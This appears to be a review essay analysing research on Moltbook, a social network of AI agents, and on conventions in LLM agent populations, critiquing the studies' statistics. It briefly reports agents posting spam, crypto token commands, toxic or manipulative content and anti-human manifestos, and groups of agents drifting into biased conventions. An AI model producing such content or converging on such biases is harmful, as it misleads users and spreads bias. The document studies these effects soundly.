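Agents were also only a few steps apart. Holtz drew a link between two agents whenever one had replied to the other. Over 97% of the 5,981 agents in this network belonged to a single connected cluster, and the average distance between two of them was 2.91 steps. A short chain of friends also connects most pairs of people on Facebook.

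Attention faded quickly, as it does on human sites. In each of seven monthly samples from February to August, De Marzo and colleagues found that most posts stopped receiving comments within hours, while a few stayed active for days.

### Why these similarities are weak evidence

The short paths in Holtz's network, close to three steps on average, are what one would expect if agents had chosen at random whom to reply to. Each agent was linked to about 21 others on average. If those links were random, an agent could reach 21 others in one step, about 440 in two and about 9,000 in three, which is more than the whole network.

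A more careful test is to rewire the network by repeatedly picking two links, say from A to B and from C to D, and swapping their ends, so that A links to D and C links to B. After many swaps, every agent still has as many incoming and outgoing links as before, but who links to whom is random. A feature that remains after the swaps doesn't depend on how agents choose their partners.

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, rewired a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 links while keeping each agent's number of links fixed. The largest connected cluster contained about the same share of agents in the real network as in the rewired versions, so the agents' activity and popularity are enough to explain why nearly all of them were connected. The test can't explain the heavy tails in the number of links per agent, because rewiring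 doesn't change those numbers.

Some features did depend on who linked to whom. In the real network, agents formed more distinct groups, and heavily connected agents dealt more with lightly connected ones. Clustering was also higher, meaning two agents linked to the same third agent were more often linked to each other.

Even these features don't require anything like friendship. Suppose half the agents are active only on Monday and half only on Tuesday, and each replies to random posts from its own day. The network will consist of two dense groups and will be more clustered than its rewired version, even though no agent prefers any other. Moltbook's agents arrived in waves and soon disappeared, so timing could explain some of the grouping.

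The clustering result is also the least certain. Hou and Ji examined sets of three agents within a random sample of 5,000 and found that closed triangles were rarer than in the rewired networks, which is hard to reconcile with higher clustering.

Activity in a network of AI agents can be heavy-tailed without any human-like sociability. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that OpenAI was testing and that had found a small public wiki they could edit. A few pages attracted many agents and most attracted few. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a model in which agents have no tastes, friends or interest in what a page is about. A simulated agent creates a new page about a quarter of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits at random. Writing on a page puts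 it back at the top of the list, so other agents are more likely to pick it next. In the model, 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

The agents at the top of a heavy-tailed distribution can also change over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that influence on Moltbook was concentrated only temporarily and that no lasting hubs formed.

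Even when AI agents' discussions closely match human data, the cause can be different. On Reddit and Twitter, discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow, so depth times width is roughly proportional to the number of comments. De Marzo and colleagues found the same relationship on Moltbook. But a discussion of 100 comments fits this relationship whether it has ten levels of ten comments or two levels of fifty. Moltbook discussions typically have about three levels whatever their size, so extra comments mostly make them wider.

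The evidence that attention fades has a similar problem. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage by which a post's total number of comments grows in each half-hour. This percentage falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as it does on Twitter. But the same pattern would appear if attention never faded and a post kept receiving two comments every half-hour. Its total would grow by 50% in the half-hour after its first hour, from 4 to 6, and by 5% in the half-hour after its tenth, from 40 to 42. Attention does fade on Moltbook, because the percentage fell somewhat faster than this and most posts went quiet within hours. However, a feed that puts new posts above old ones would be enough to cause that.

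### Wide, shallow conversations

The differences from human networks are in how individual agents interact. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, while Reddit conversations that develop commonly run to ten or more levels of replies. More than a third of all messages were exact copies of another message. Seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages, and several of them promoted cryptocurrencies.

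Zerhoudi and colleagues studied forty days of activity, with a total of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. The first comment on a post, if there was one, typically arrived within 55 seconds. In 85.6% of commented threads, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4%, the original poster never commented. On Reddit, posters take part in roughly 30% to 40% of their own threads. The abstract describes the 91.4% as a share of authors, but it is a share of threads (474,644 of 519,297), so a few prolific posters who never return could account for many of those threads.

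The 85.6% figure also exaggerates the difference. A thread with one comment is flat by definition, and the median thread had only two commenters. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some nested replies when they collected the data, which makes threads look flatter than they were. Larger discussions on Moltbook are shallow but usually not flat. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat.

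*Form Without Function* reports some figures inconsistently. It gives the number of posts with comments as 530,244 in one place and 519,297 in another, and the share of agents that had stopped before the end of the study as either 92.7% or 96.5%. These differences have little effect on the overall findings. The discrepancy is larger for the overlap in vocabulary between a comment and the post it answers, which is 0.69% in one passage and 3.2% in another.

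Both overlaps are small, but short comments on long posts score low on this measure even when they are relevant. If a comment has 20 different words and half of them occur in a post with 150 different words, the two share 10 of the 160 different words they contain between them, or about 6%. It is hard to know how unusual 3% is without the same measurement on human threads.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a language model trained to recognise how one statement in an argument relates to another. It found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2%, and disagreement in only 0.01%. The model was trained on human debates, so it may miss some ways agents disagree, but the disagreement rate is so low that agents probably argue much less than people.

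The platform's design offers a simple explanation for why agents were absent from the discussions under their own posts. Until about 1 March, their checklist had no step for looking at replies to those posts. The lack of argument is harder to explain this way, and it can't come from imitating human forums, where people argue all the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues point to the training that makes language models agreeable.

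### How often do agents answer back?

Interaction reciprocity is the share of directed links that are returned. When A has replied to B, the link counts as returned if B has ever replied to A. This is a much weaker condition than direct reciprocity in a repeated game.

Published estimates for Moltbook differ almost twentyfold. Holtz reports 19.7%, Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3%, and the first version of Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which uses data up to 5 February, gives 1.1%.

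| Study | Period in 2026 | What creates a link from A to B | Directed links | Returned pairs | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | A replies to any post or comment by B | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% |
| Li | 27 January–5 February | A comments on a post by B | 68,207 | 371 | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | A interacts with B | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% |

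All three calculations count each returned pair as two links, so Holtz's 6,899 pairs make 13,798 returned links out of 70,145. The 3.3% also requires counting each pair as two links. Dividing 18,855 by 1,151,825, as the paper's wording suggests, would give 1.6%.

Measured reciprocity depends heavily on how a link is defined. Suppose A writes a post, B comments on it, and A answers the comment. Holtz counts a link in each direction, so the pair is reciprocal. Li counts only comments on posts, so A's answer creates no link, and the pair becomes reciprocal only if A also comments on one of B's posts. Holtz's data contain about 8,000 replies to comments. If most of these replies came from post authors answering their commenters, they could account for most of the 6,899 reciprocal pairs.

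A longer observation period gives agents more time to answer, which raises reciprocity. But it also includes more agents that become inactive before they can answer and more accounts that comment on everything, which lowers reciprocity. For example, if ten spam accounts each commented on posts by 3,000 different agents and nobody answered, adding those 30,000 one-way links to Holtz's network would lower reciprocity from 19.7% to 13.8%.

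The datasets probably differ in coverage too, since Li's has fewer links than Holtz's despite spanning almost three times as many days. The studies differ in too many ways for the three figures to show that agents became less responsive over time.

The comparison with people is also rough. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30% to 60% for human online communities and 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure measures mutual follows, not mutual replies. Holtz's estimate is close to the Twitter figure and below the 30% to 60% range.

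If the links in Holtz's data were spread evenly at random, only about 0.2% would be returned, far fewer than Holtz found. But agents that reply to many others will sometimes reply to each other by chance. Hou and Ji accounted for this by comparing the network with randomly rewired versions that kept each agent's activity fixed. Groups of three containing mutual links were rarer in the real network than in the rewired ones, which suggests that agents on Moltbook return replies less often than their activity levels alone would predict.

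### How much of it was people?

All of this assumes that the agents were acting on their own. Li tried to test this using the timing of posts, since an agent that follows its heartbeat should post at even intervals unless an operator steps in.

Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of 0.18. Gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 15.6 hours have the same average but give a ratio of 1.7. Li treats accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were influenced by people, and the rest were in between.

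Li then looked for the accounts that started six widespread themes, including the talk of consciousness, the crustacean religion and the manifestos against humanity. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concludes that people drove most of the content that made Moltbook famous.

The conclusion may be right, but the timing evidence is weaker than it looks. If only 15.3% of accounts count as autonomous, six accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones 37% of the time.

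The ratio also misclassifies agents that choose when to post. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every half-hour and posts at random one time in ten, without human interference. Its ratio is about 0.95, just under the level that Li attributes to people. (For an agent that posts with probability p each time it wakes, the ratio is the square root of 1 − p.) The ratio would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke. Irregular timing is also common among plainly automated accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the busiest agents and found 99 of them irregular, most with gaps of seconds or minutes, a pace no human typist could keep up.

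Li's main check uses a shutdown of the site in early February, after which operators had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown itself makes accounts irregular if Li counts the gap it caused like any other. For example, an agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a ratio of 1.5. Accounts that returned at once also had attentive owners, but those owners didn't necessarily write the posts.

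The reported dates also conflict. Li describes the shutdown as lasting 44 hours, but the start and end times in the first version of the paper are almost 68 hours apart. Either way, the site would have been offline on 2 February, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity that day, and Hou and Ji downloaded their data from the site that morning.

In the first version, Li reported that irregular accounts also posted more promotional content and more often belonged to owners without followers. Li later used more data but a simpler measure of content, and found no significant relationship between timing and either promotional content or whether owners had followers.

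Some better evidence of human involvement doesn't depend on the rhythm of posting. Li reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. In the data up to 5 February, Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on one day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person was running a script.

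Another of the six themes came from the site itself. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today", and agents often called their operators "my human". This looked to observers like a custom the agents had developed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues say Moltbook had no bot farms, because almost every linked X account controlled exactly one agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description. De Marzo and colleagues argue there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. People could not have typed every comment by hand, but a single script can post tens of thousands.

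Human involvement most weakens claims about what agents choose to talk about. A post about consciousness isn't good evidence of an agent's own tendencies if a person may have asked for it. The broad statistical patterns are more reliable. De Marzo and colleagues still found heavy tails and shallow threads after removing the 0.8% of posts that were flooded with spam, which held about half of all stored comments. Measured reciprocity could be too high or too low, because spam lowers it and operators who tell their agents to answer commenters raise it. An operator also chose the personality and goals of every agent, including those that nobody touched after setting them up.

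### A simulated network for comparison

In a simulation, researchers know that no person is secretly posting. For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a minimal platform where language-model agents could post, repost and follow one another. They based the agents' profiles on respondents to an American election survey. Three familiar problems of human social media appeared. Agents mostly followed others who shared their politics, a small elite received most of the attention, and more partisan voices gained more influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, and found only modest improvements and some harm. They suggest that the cause may be a feedback loop in which reposts bring an account new followers, who then see and repost its later posts.

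Only some of this holds on Moltbook. Attention is concentrated there too, but no hubs last, which suggests that no stable elite forms. Political camps are much harder to find. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed only 0.3% of posts and comments as political. Most agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 97.9% never posted in a community that matched their description. Of the communities with more than a handful of posts, 92.5% contained nearly every topic. For most of the forty days, the site's instructions discouraged agents from following one another, which would have weakened any loop between reposts and followers.

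The political profiles may therefore explain much of the partisan sorting in the simulation. A model playing a committed Republican or Democrat can draw on plenty of human text about how such people behave, while Moltbook didn't assign its agents a party. If so, the political camps come from imitation, and the concentration of attention has more to do with the platform. But the two networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question. Rerunning the simulation with the same rules but no political profiles would test this more directly.

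## Do AI agents respond to approval and rank?

Agents on Moltbook can vote on one another's posts and comments. Each upvote adds one point to the author's karma, a public running score, and each downvote subtracts one (*How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, 2026). Researchers disagree about whether this feedback affects the agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards. But according to The Decoder's news report *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, another study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which covers roughly 290,000 posts by nearly 39,000 authors, shows that upvotes, comments and direct engagement have no measurable effect on how agents operate.

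### Two ways to measure a response to votes

Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They took a share above half to mean that the upvotes had made the agent post more. When they ranked about 45,000 agents by karma, the average share fell from about 60% at the top to about 35% near the middle. Below that, it was too erratic to interpret. They conclude that approval encourages posting, especially among popular agents.

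Even if an agent ignores its votes, we should expect fewer than half of its posts to come after its most popular one, so half is the wrong benchmark. Suppose an agent writes n posts without looking at its votes, and each post is equally likely to be the most popular. On average, (n − 1)/2 posts will follow the most popular one, a share of (n − 1)/(2n). That is 45% for ten posts and 33% for three. A share of 35% is about what we would expect from agents that wrote three or four posts and ignored their votes.

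The 60% at the top needs another explanation, which could be timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 90.1% of posts received a comment in the week before 5 February and only 32.0% in the week after. If votes were also easier to get early on, an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one, with most of its posts still to come. If agents with ten posts always had their most popular post among the first three, an average of about 80% of their posts would come after it, whether or not they cared about votes. Posting more could also be a cause of high karma rather than a result, because an agent that keeps posting after its most popular post has more chances to collect karma.

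Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the agents' descriptions of themselves, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Among 9,214 agents, average similarity to the description fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. The researchers interpreted this as a drift in identity caused by the reward. But in the same data, the similarity of agents' posts and comments to their descriptions also fell during their first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, in a comparison that didn't take votes into account.

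Automated posts make the comparison even harder. About 57% of the posts in the dataset are machine-readable commands for creating and trading a token, and more than 356,000 of these appeared on 9 February. An agent that joined in would have written many of its posts after an earlier popular one, and these new posts would look nothing like the agent's description. Repeating both calculations around a randomly chosen post from each agent would show how much of the change is unrelated to approval.

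*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* includes a comparison of this kind. It takes ten consecutive posts by an agent, picks out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checks whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. For example, an agent that responds to votes should write more about chess if its chess posts do well and its cooking posts don't.

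They then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. Shuffling leaves the posts and their order unchanged, so a spam flood or gradual drift affects the real and shuffled results alike. The two sets of results nearly matched, and both centred on zero, whether the researchers compared meaning or wording. Commenting had no visible influence either. An agent's next twenty posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

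This is the sounder inference, but it is narrower than The Decoder's summary. The test measures what agents write, not how often, so approval could still affect how much they post. It also includes only agents with at least twenty posts, while the average in Feng and colleagues' data is seven. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. If eight of an agent's ten posts score zero, the "top three" include a post that nobody voted for, and the "bottom three" are picked arbitrarily from tied posts. Strong approval is rare, so the test could miss a real response to it.

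A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one from 2013, in which a single added upvote on a human platform made further upvotes 32% more likely. Researchers could upvote random posts on Moltbook and check whether their authors then post more or differently compared with authors whose posts received no added upvote.

Approval can affect an agent only if the agent notices it and keeps some record of it. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, an OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading its log of the current and previous day. It could therefore write a post similar to one that did well the day before, but only if it had looked up the votes and logged the result.

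### Disapproval is rare, at least in votes

Moltbook's agents almost never downvote. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, downvotes on posts amount to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes are typically 10% to 20% of all votes. The 6.7 million Moltbook comments received only 1,084 downvotes, and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes.

Even the accounts that post the most harmful content receive few downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to label toxic, manipulative and malicious content. The ten accounts that produced the most of it had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1. They drew proportionally fewer downvotes than the site as a whole, where the ratio is about 196 to 1. The classifier will have made mistakes, but it would have to be wrong about most of these accounts' output for the votes to suggest that downvotes penalise harmful content.

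Some agents object in words. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token commands, of which 305 were complaints. A typical one was that every other post was spam. The agents may have learned to complain about spam from human text, since people do so on nearly every forum. The complaints were also very few compared with the roughly 600,000 token posts, and there is no evidence that they made anyone stop.

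Agents may respond more readily to hostility in the thread they are reading. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. Hostile posts don't necessarily cause hostile comments, since a contentious topic could produce both. But we would expect this pattern from a language model that continues in the tone of the text it is processing. Matching tone doesn't require the agent to remember anything afterwards, whereas learning from votes does.

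Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that votes don't track quality, mainly because a post's length barely correlates with its upvotes (r = 0.063, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). But length is a poor measure of quality, and a linear correlation can miss a great deal when a few posts collect most of the votes. The same study found that posts of 500 words or more drew some engagement 84.8% of the time, compared with 16.6% for posts of ten words or fewer. Content evidently affects whether a post gets noticed, if only because many of the shortest posts are token commands.

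### Who has karma, and does anyone defer to it?

Upvotes on Moltbook are distributed extremely unequally. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, and accounts that arrived early received a disproportionate share of attention. The study suggests that public vote counts and trending feeds make popular posts more popular, as they do on human platforms, which would make the inequality an effect of the platform's design.

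Karma is a strange measure of standing. The median agent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data has one point, while the highest-ranked agent has 235,000 despite having only four posts. The top five agents together have 551,000, about a sixth of all karma, and Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that these accounts received it from outside the normal system. Feng and colleagues' data include a score of 14.6 million, although Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only about four million upvotes on all the posts and comments they collected. Votes on deleted posts may explain part of the gap, but karma on this scale can't be just a count of approval for posts that other agents can see.

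These outliers may also explain why two studies disagree on whether agents with more karma have more followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no relationship (r = 0.001), while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a moderate one (r = 0.43). A handful of accounts with enormous karma and few followers can pull the correlation towards zero even when karma and follower counts rise together among the other accounts. The second study presents its result as confirmation that karma indicates trust among agents, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because an account that appears often in the feed can gain both votes and followers without being trusted.

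Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 95.8% of posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma drew engagement, far above the site's average. The comparison is partly circular, because an agent's karma includes upvotes on those same posts, so it doesn't establish that agents defer to rank. Showing deference would require an experiment that presented posts of the same quality with randomly assigned high or low karma scores.

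Cha and Kim (2026), in *The Synthetic Social Graph*, studied prestige on Moltbook using 184,203 posts from the second half of April. They again found that prestige had a heavy-tailed distribution among the 2,090 authors they scored. This describes who has prestige, but it doesn't show that other agents treat those authors differently because of it or that anyone is trying to get it.

Cha and Kim found that agents that openly present themselves as AI agents received 71.7% fewer upvotes per post overall than agents that didn't. But when they compared agents with similar numbers of posts, those that presented themselves as AI agents received more upvotes among the more active half. An agent that tries to win votes by copying whatever does well on average could therefore copy the wrong behaviour. Only 0.9% of posts received any downvotes, the same share that Zerhoudi and colleagues found up to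 early March.

Agents can't defer to a leading figure they don't know about. The Decoder describes a test in which researchers published 45 posts asking about influential users and notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and five of those drew answers that named a user or post, most of which were invalid or nonexistent. With so few replies, the test is weak evidence of what the agents that didn't reply would have answered, but the results show no sign of a shared view of who is influential.

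### When the instructions changed

If the platform explanation is right, agents' behaviour should change when the platform's rules do, whatever the agents care about. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated six changes to Moltbook's instruction files between January and March, using archived copies, and compared activity before and after each. They conclude, more strongly than their figures support, that hard constraints changed behaviour at once, while advice such as upvoting good posts had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

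| Change in 2026 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on new agents | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February: no crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| About 1 March: don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March: upvote what you enjoy | Comments with upvotes | 4.4% | 4.8% |
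| | Posts with upvotes | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| About 1 March: answer activity on your own posts first | Threads in which the author takes part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

The limits on new agents allowed three posts and 20 comments in the first 24 hours. Posts per agent hardly changed, going from 3.8 to 3.6, but comments per agent fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit. A cap of 20 could produce such a low average only if a few very busy agents had written nearly all the earlier comments. The mix of new agents probably changed too. Almost three times as many arrived in the week after the limits took effect, which was also the week of the token flood, and an account set up to issue token commands has no reason to comment.

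The ban on crypto promotion coincided with a general collapse in posting. Crypto posts in the main community fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This implies that other posts, which the ban didn't cover, fell by about 79%. The ban therefore doesn't explain most of the decline.

Part of the drop in posting in March may be the end of a surge. Posting had jumped from about 12,000 to 32,000 posts a day after 25 February, when Moltbook introduced a puzzle to verify new posts and relaxed its advice on following. It later fell to 17,616 a day, which was still above the earlier level.

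The two steps that asked agents to *do* something social had little effect. The new checklist told them to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy", but the share of comments with upvotes rose by less than half a percentage point and the share of posts with upvotes fell. Agents were no more likely to join the threads under their own posts, although the checklist now made replying there the first priority. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change. They also split the data at 5 March, when the archive captured the new file, so some of the "before" days may already reflect the new instructions.

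The distinction between hard constraints and soft advice is also unclear. The instruction not to post merely because time has passed leaves the decision to the agent, as advice does, but Zerhoudi and colleagues credit it with the largest drop in posting. The ban on crypto promotion, though a hard constraint, was only a sentence in an instruction file.

The platform explanation is plausible but incomplete. Agents are unlikely to vote regularly if nothing in their routine tells them to, but adding a voting step didn't quickly produce the votes. Many of the busiest accounts act far too often to be following the half-hourly checklist. For the rest, the model's own habits may matter. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute agents' absence from the threads they started to the missing checklist step in one place and to the model in another.

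### Deferring to rank and seeking it

An agent can defer to rank without seeking it. Human text contains many examples of junior people deferring to professors, managers and judges, and a language model may have learned to do the same whenever it encounters the word "senior". Under the incentive explanation, an agent would seek rank only if rank helped it achieve its goals.

Deference can also be a sensible use of information. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so neither has a reason to defer. If one is instead right 80% of the time, it will be right in 63% of their disagreements (0.24 out of 0.38), and the other should defer to it. An agent that knows only that its partner is labelled "senior" might reasonably guess that the partner is more accurate.

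An experimenter could separate habit from inference by assigning rank labels at random and then showing both agents a long record in which they did equally well. An agent that treats the label as evidence of ability should then stop deferring. One that still defers to the "senior" partner is responding to the label itself, which suggests imitation.

An experimenter could test for rank-seeking by letting agents buy a higher rank for one point and varying whether that rank earns them three points or nothing. Agents that buy it only when it earns points are responding to the incentive. Agents that also buy it when it earns nothing may have learned from people that titles are desirable.

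On Moltbook, karma is close to a worthless title, since agents earn nothing by taking part. By contrast, The Decoder reports that the researchers who studied socialisation saw tokens spread across thousands of posts, and took this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when interaction is directly tied to incentives. But a token can be worth money to an operator, who can tell an agent to issue it or write a script that does. The operator may then be the only one responding to the incentive.

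Training could make a model seek approval for its own sake. If a developer used votes as the reward, the model might keep seeking them on a site where they brought it no benefit. Comparing the model with a version from before that training, on the same site and with the same instructions, would show whether the habit came from the reward or from the human text it had learned from.

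## Do groups of AI agents develop shared conventions and norms?

A convention is an arbitrary choice among options that would work equally well if everyone expected them, such as greeting people with a handshake or a bow. A norm is a shared view of how one ought to act, such as dividing money fairly, and people often follow it even when doing so leaves them worse off. Agents in a group may behave alike because each started with the same habit or because they adjusted to one another. To find out whether a pattern was already present in the model, a researcher can question a single agent with no partner or interaction history.

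### Fairness that models bring with them

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) does this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers almost nothing. But human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is half.

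The study tested six models at stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model was told either to play for itself or to advise a person. The prompt described the other player as either a person or an AI, but no second player took part. Each combination ran 50 times, with a fresh instance each time. The models were also prompted separately for the lowest share they would accept as responders.

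Araujo and Uhlig describe three types of behaviour. In "Spock mode" a model keeps nearly everything when it proposes a split and accepts even very small offers when it responds. In "human mode" it makes fair offers and rejects low ones, and in "altruistic mode" it gives away well over half. The same model can switch between modes when the stake or the players change.

| Model | Average offer | Change if the other player is human, when playing for itself | Change if the other player is human, when advising a person |
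|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | +11 points | +3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −8 | −40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | 33% | +20 | +37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −22 | +15 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +15 | +1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | +33 | +1 |

The models are usually more generous to people than to other AIs, but Gemma is much less generous to people, and which group Llama 3.3 favours depends on whom it is playing for. Most models also offer a smaller share of the total when the stakes rise.

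A model's offers can depend more on whom it plays for than on whom it plays against. By one of Araujo and Uhlig's estimates, Llama 3.3 offers another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. A model loses nothing by giving away the dollars in a prompt, but a helpful assistant has a reason to keep money that belongs to its user. The generous offers may therefore be poor evidence of how the model would treat a partner when something it needs is at stake. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generosity comes from training on human feedback, which rewards helpful and polite answers, but this is a guess because they didn't compare models before and after that training.

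A model might also be recalling published ultimatum experiments. Based on the models' stated reasons, Araujo and Uhlig think this plays little or no role, though they warn that such reasons are an unreliable guide to what produced an offer. Changing the payoffs is a better test. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave responders fixed offers out of 100 points, then changed the rule so that they received 40 points for refusing. Under that rule, an agent that maximises its points should refuse any offer below 40.

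Only one of twelve small open-weight models moved its acceptance threshold to the right place. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which looks like imitation because people have a similar threshold in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, so it was following neither the payoffs nor the human pattern.

### How a convention spreads

The naming game is the standard experiment on conventions, which need interaction to form. In the human version, described in the Daily Pennsylvanian's *the name game* (2015), two people see a picture of a face and each types a name for it. They earn money if the names match and lose money if they don't. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, found that groups could settle on a shared name this way, although participants had no information about the whole group and no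 reward for group-wide agreement.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the people in the game with language-model agents.

1. A program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in a random order, along with a record of its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points.
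3. Each agent picks a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. The program updates both records and picks another pair.

Groups converged on a single letter with all four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group. Groups using any model except Llama 2, the oldest, converged within about 15 rounds of 24 interactions, or roughly 30 interactions per agent. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

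Flint Ashery and colleagues examined the process more closely with just two letters, Q and M. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After one mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. These two habits alone would not create a convention, because a Q-user and an M-user who met would swap letters, leaving the group with as many users of each as before.

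When agents have longer memories, a letter that gets slightly ahead by luck can pull further ahead. An agent whose only experience is a mismatch while playing M stays with M 0.5% of the time. If it also remembers an earlier success with M, it stays 16% of the time. Agents that use the more common letter match more often, so they tend to remember more successes and keep their letter more often when they meet an agent using a different one.

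### Biases that appear only in groups

Some letters became the convention far more often than would be expected if all were equally good. When the full alphabet was available, this happened because individual agents preferred certain letters, and nearly every agent picked A on its first move. But groups favoured particular letters even when single agents had no measurable preference, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

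The Q and M experiment shows how a group can develop a bias that a test of a single agent's first choice would not detect. Llama 3.1 chose M on its first move 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. But once the model has some history, it treats the two letters differently. After one success and then a mismatch, agents using M stay with it 16% of the time, while agents using Q stay with it only 6% of the time. If a Q-user and an M-user with one success each meet and mismatch, the Q-user will choose M next time with probability 0.94 and the M-user with probability 0.16. On average, 1.10 of the two will then choose M, compared with one before. Over many meetings, this small gain can lead the group to settle on M.

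Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the work to GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama 3.1, this time using pairs of socially loaded words as the options. They extracted each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of different sizes. When the options were "her" and "his", groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although the single agents' preferences were nearly identical. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

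Larger groups were also more predictable. With "White" and "African" as the options, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out and the model's slight bias determines the result. An operator who tests ten agents and then deploys ten thousand may therefore get a different convention from the one seen in testing.

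### How many dissenters does it take?

A convention can also change if some members refuse to follow it. In the human version of this experiment, Centola and colleagues (2018) planted participants who kept entering an alternative name throughout the game. The rest of the group switched to that name once the planted participants made up about a quarter of the group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups of agents in full agreement on one of two letters, then added agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A single agent was enough in groups of 48 with Llama 3, while Llama 2 required 16 agents out of 24, a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters. The agents have a tipping point, as people do, but it varies too widely for the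 human figure to be a useful guide.

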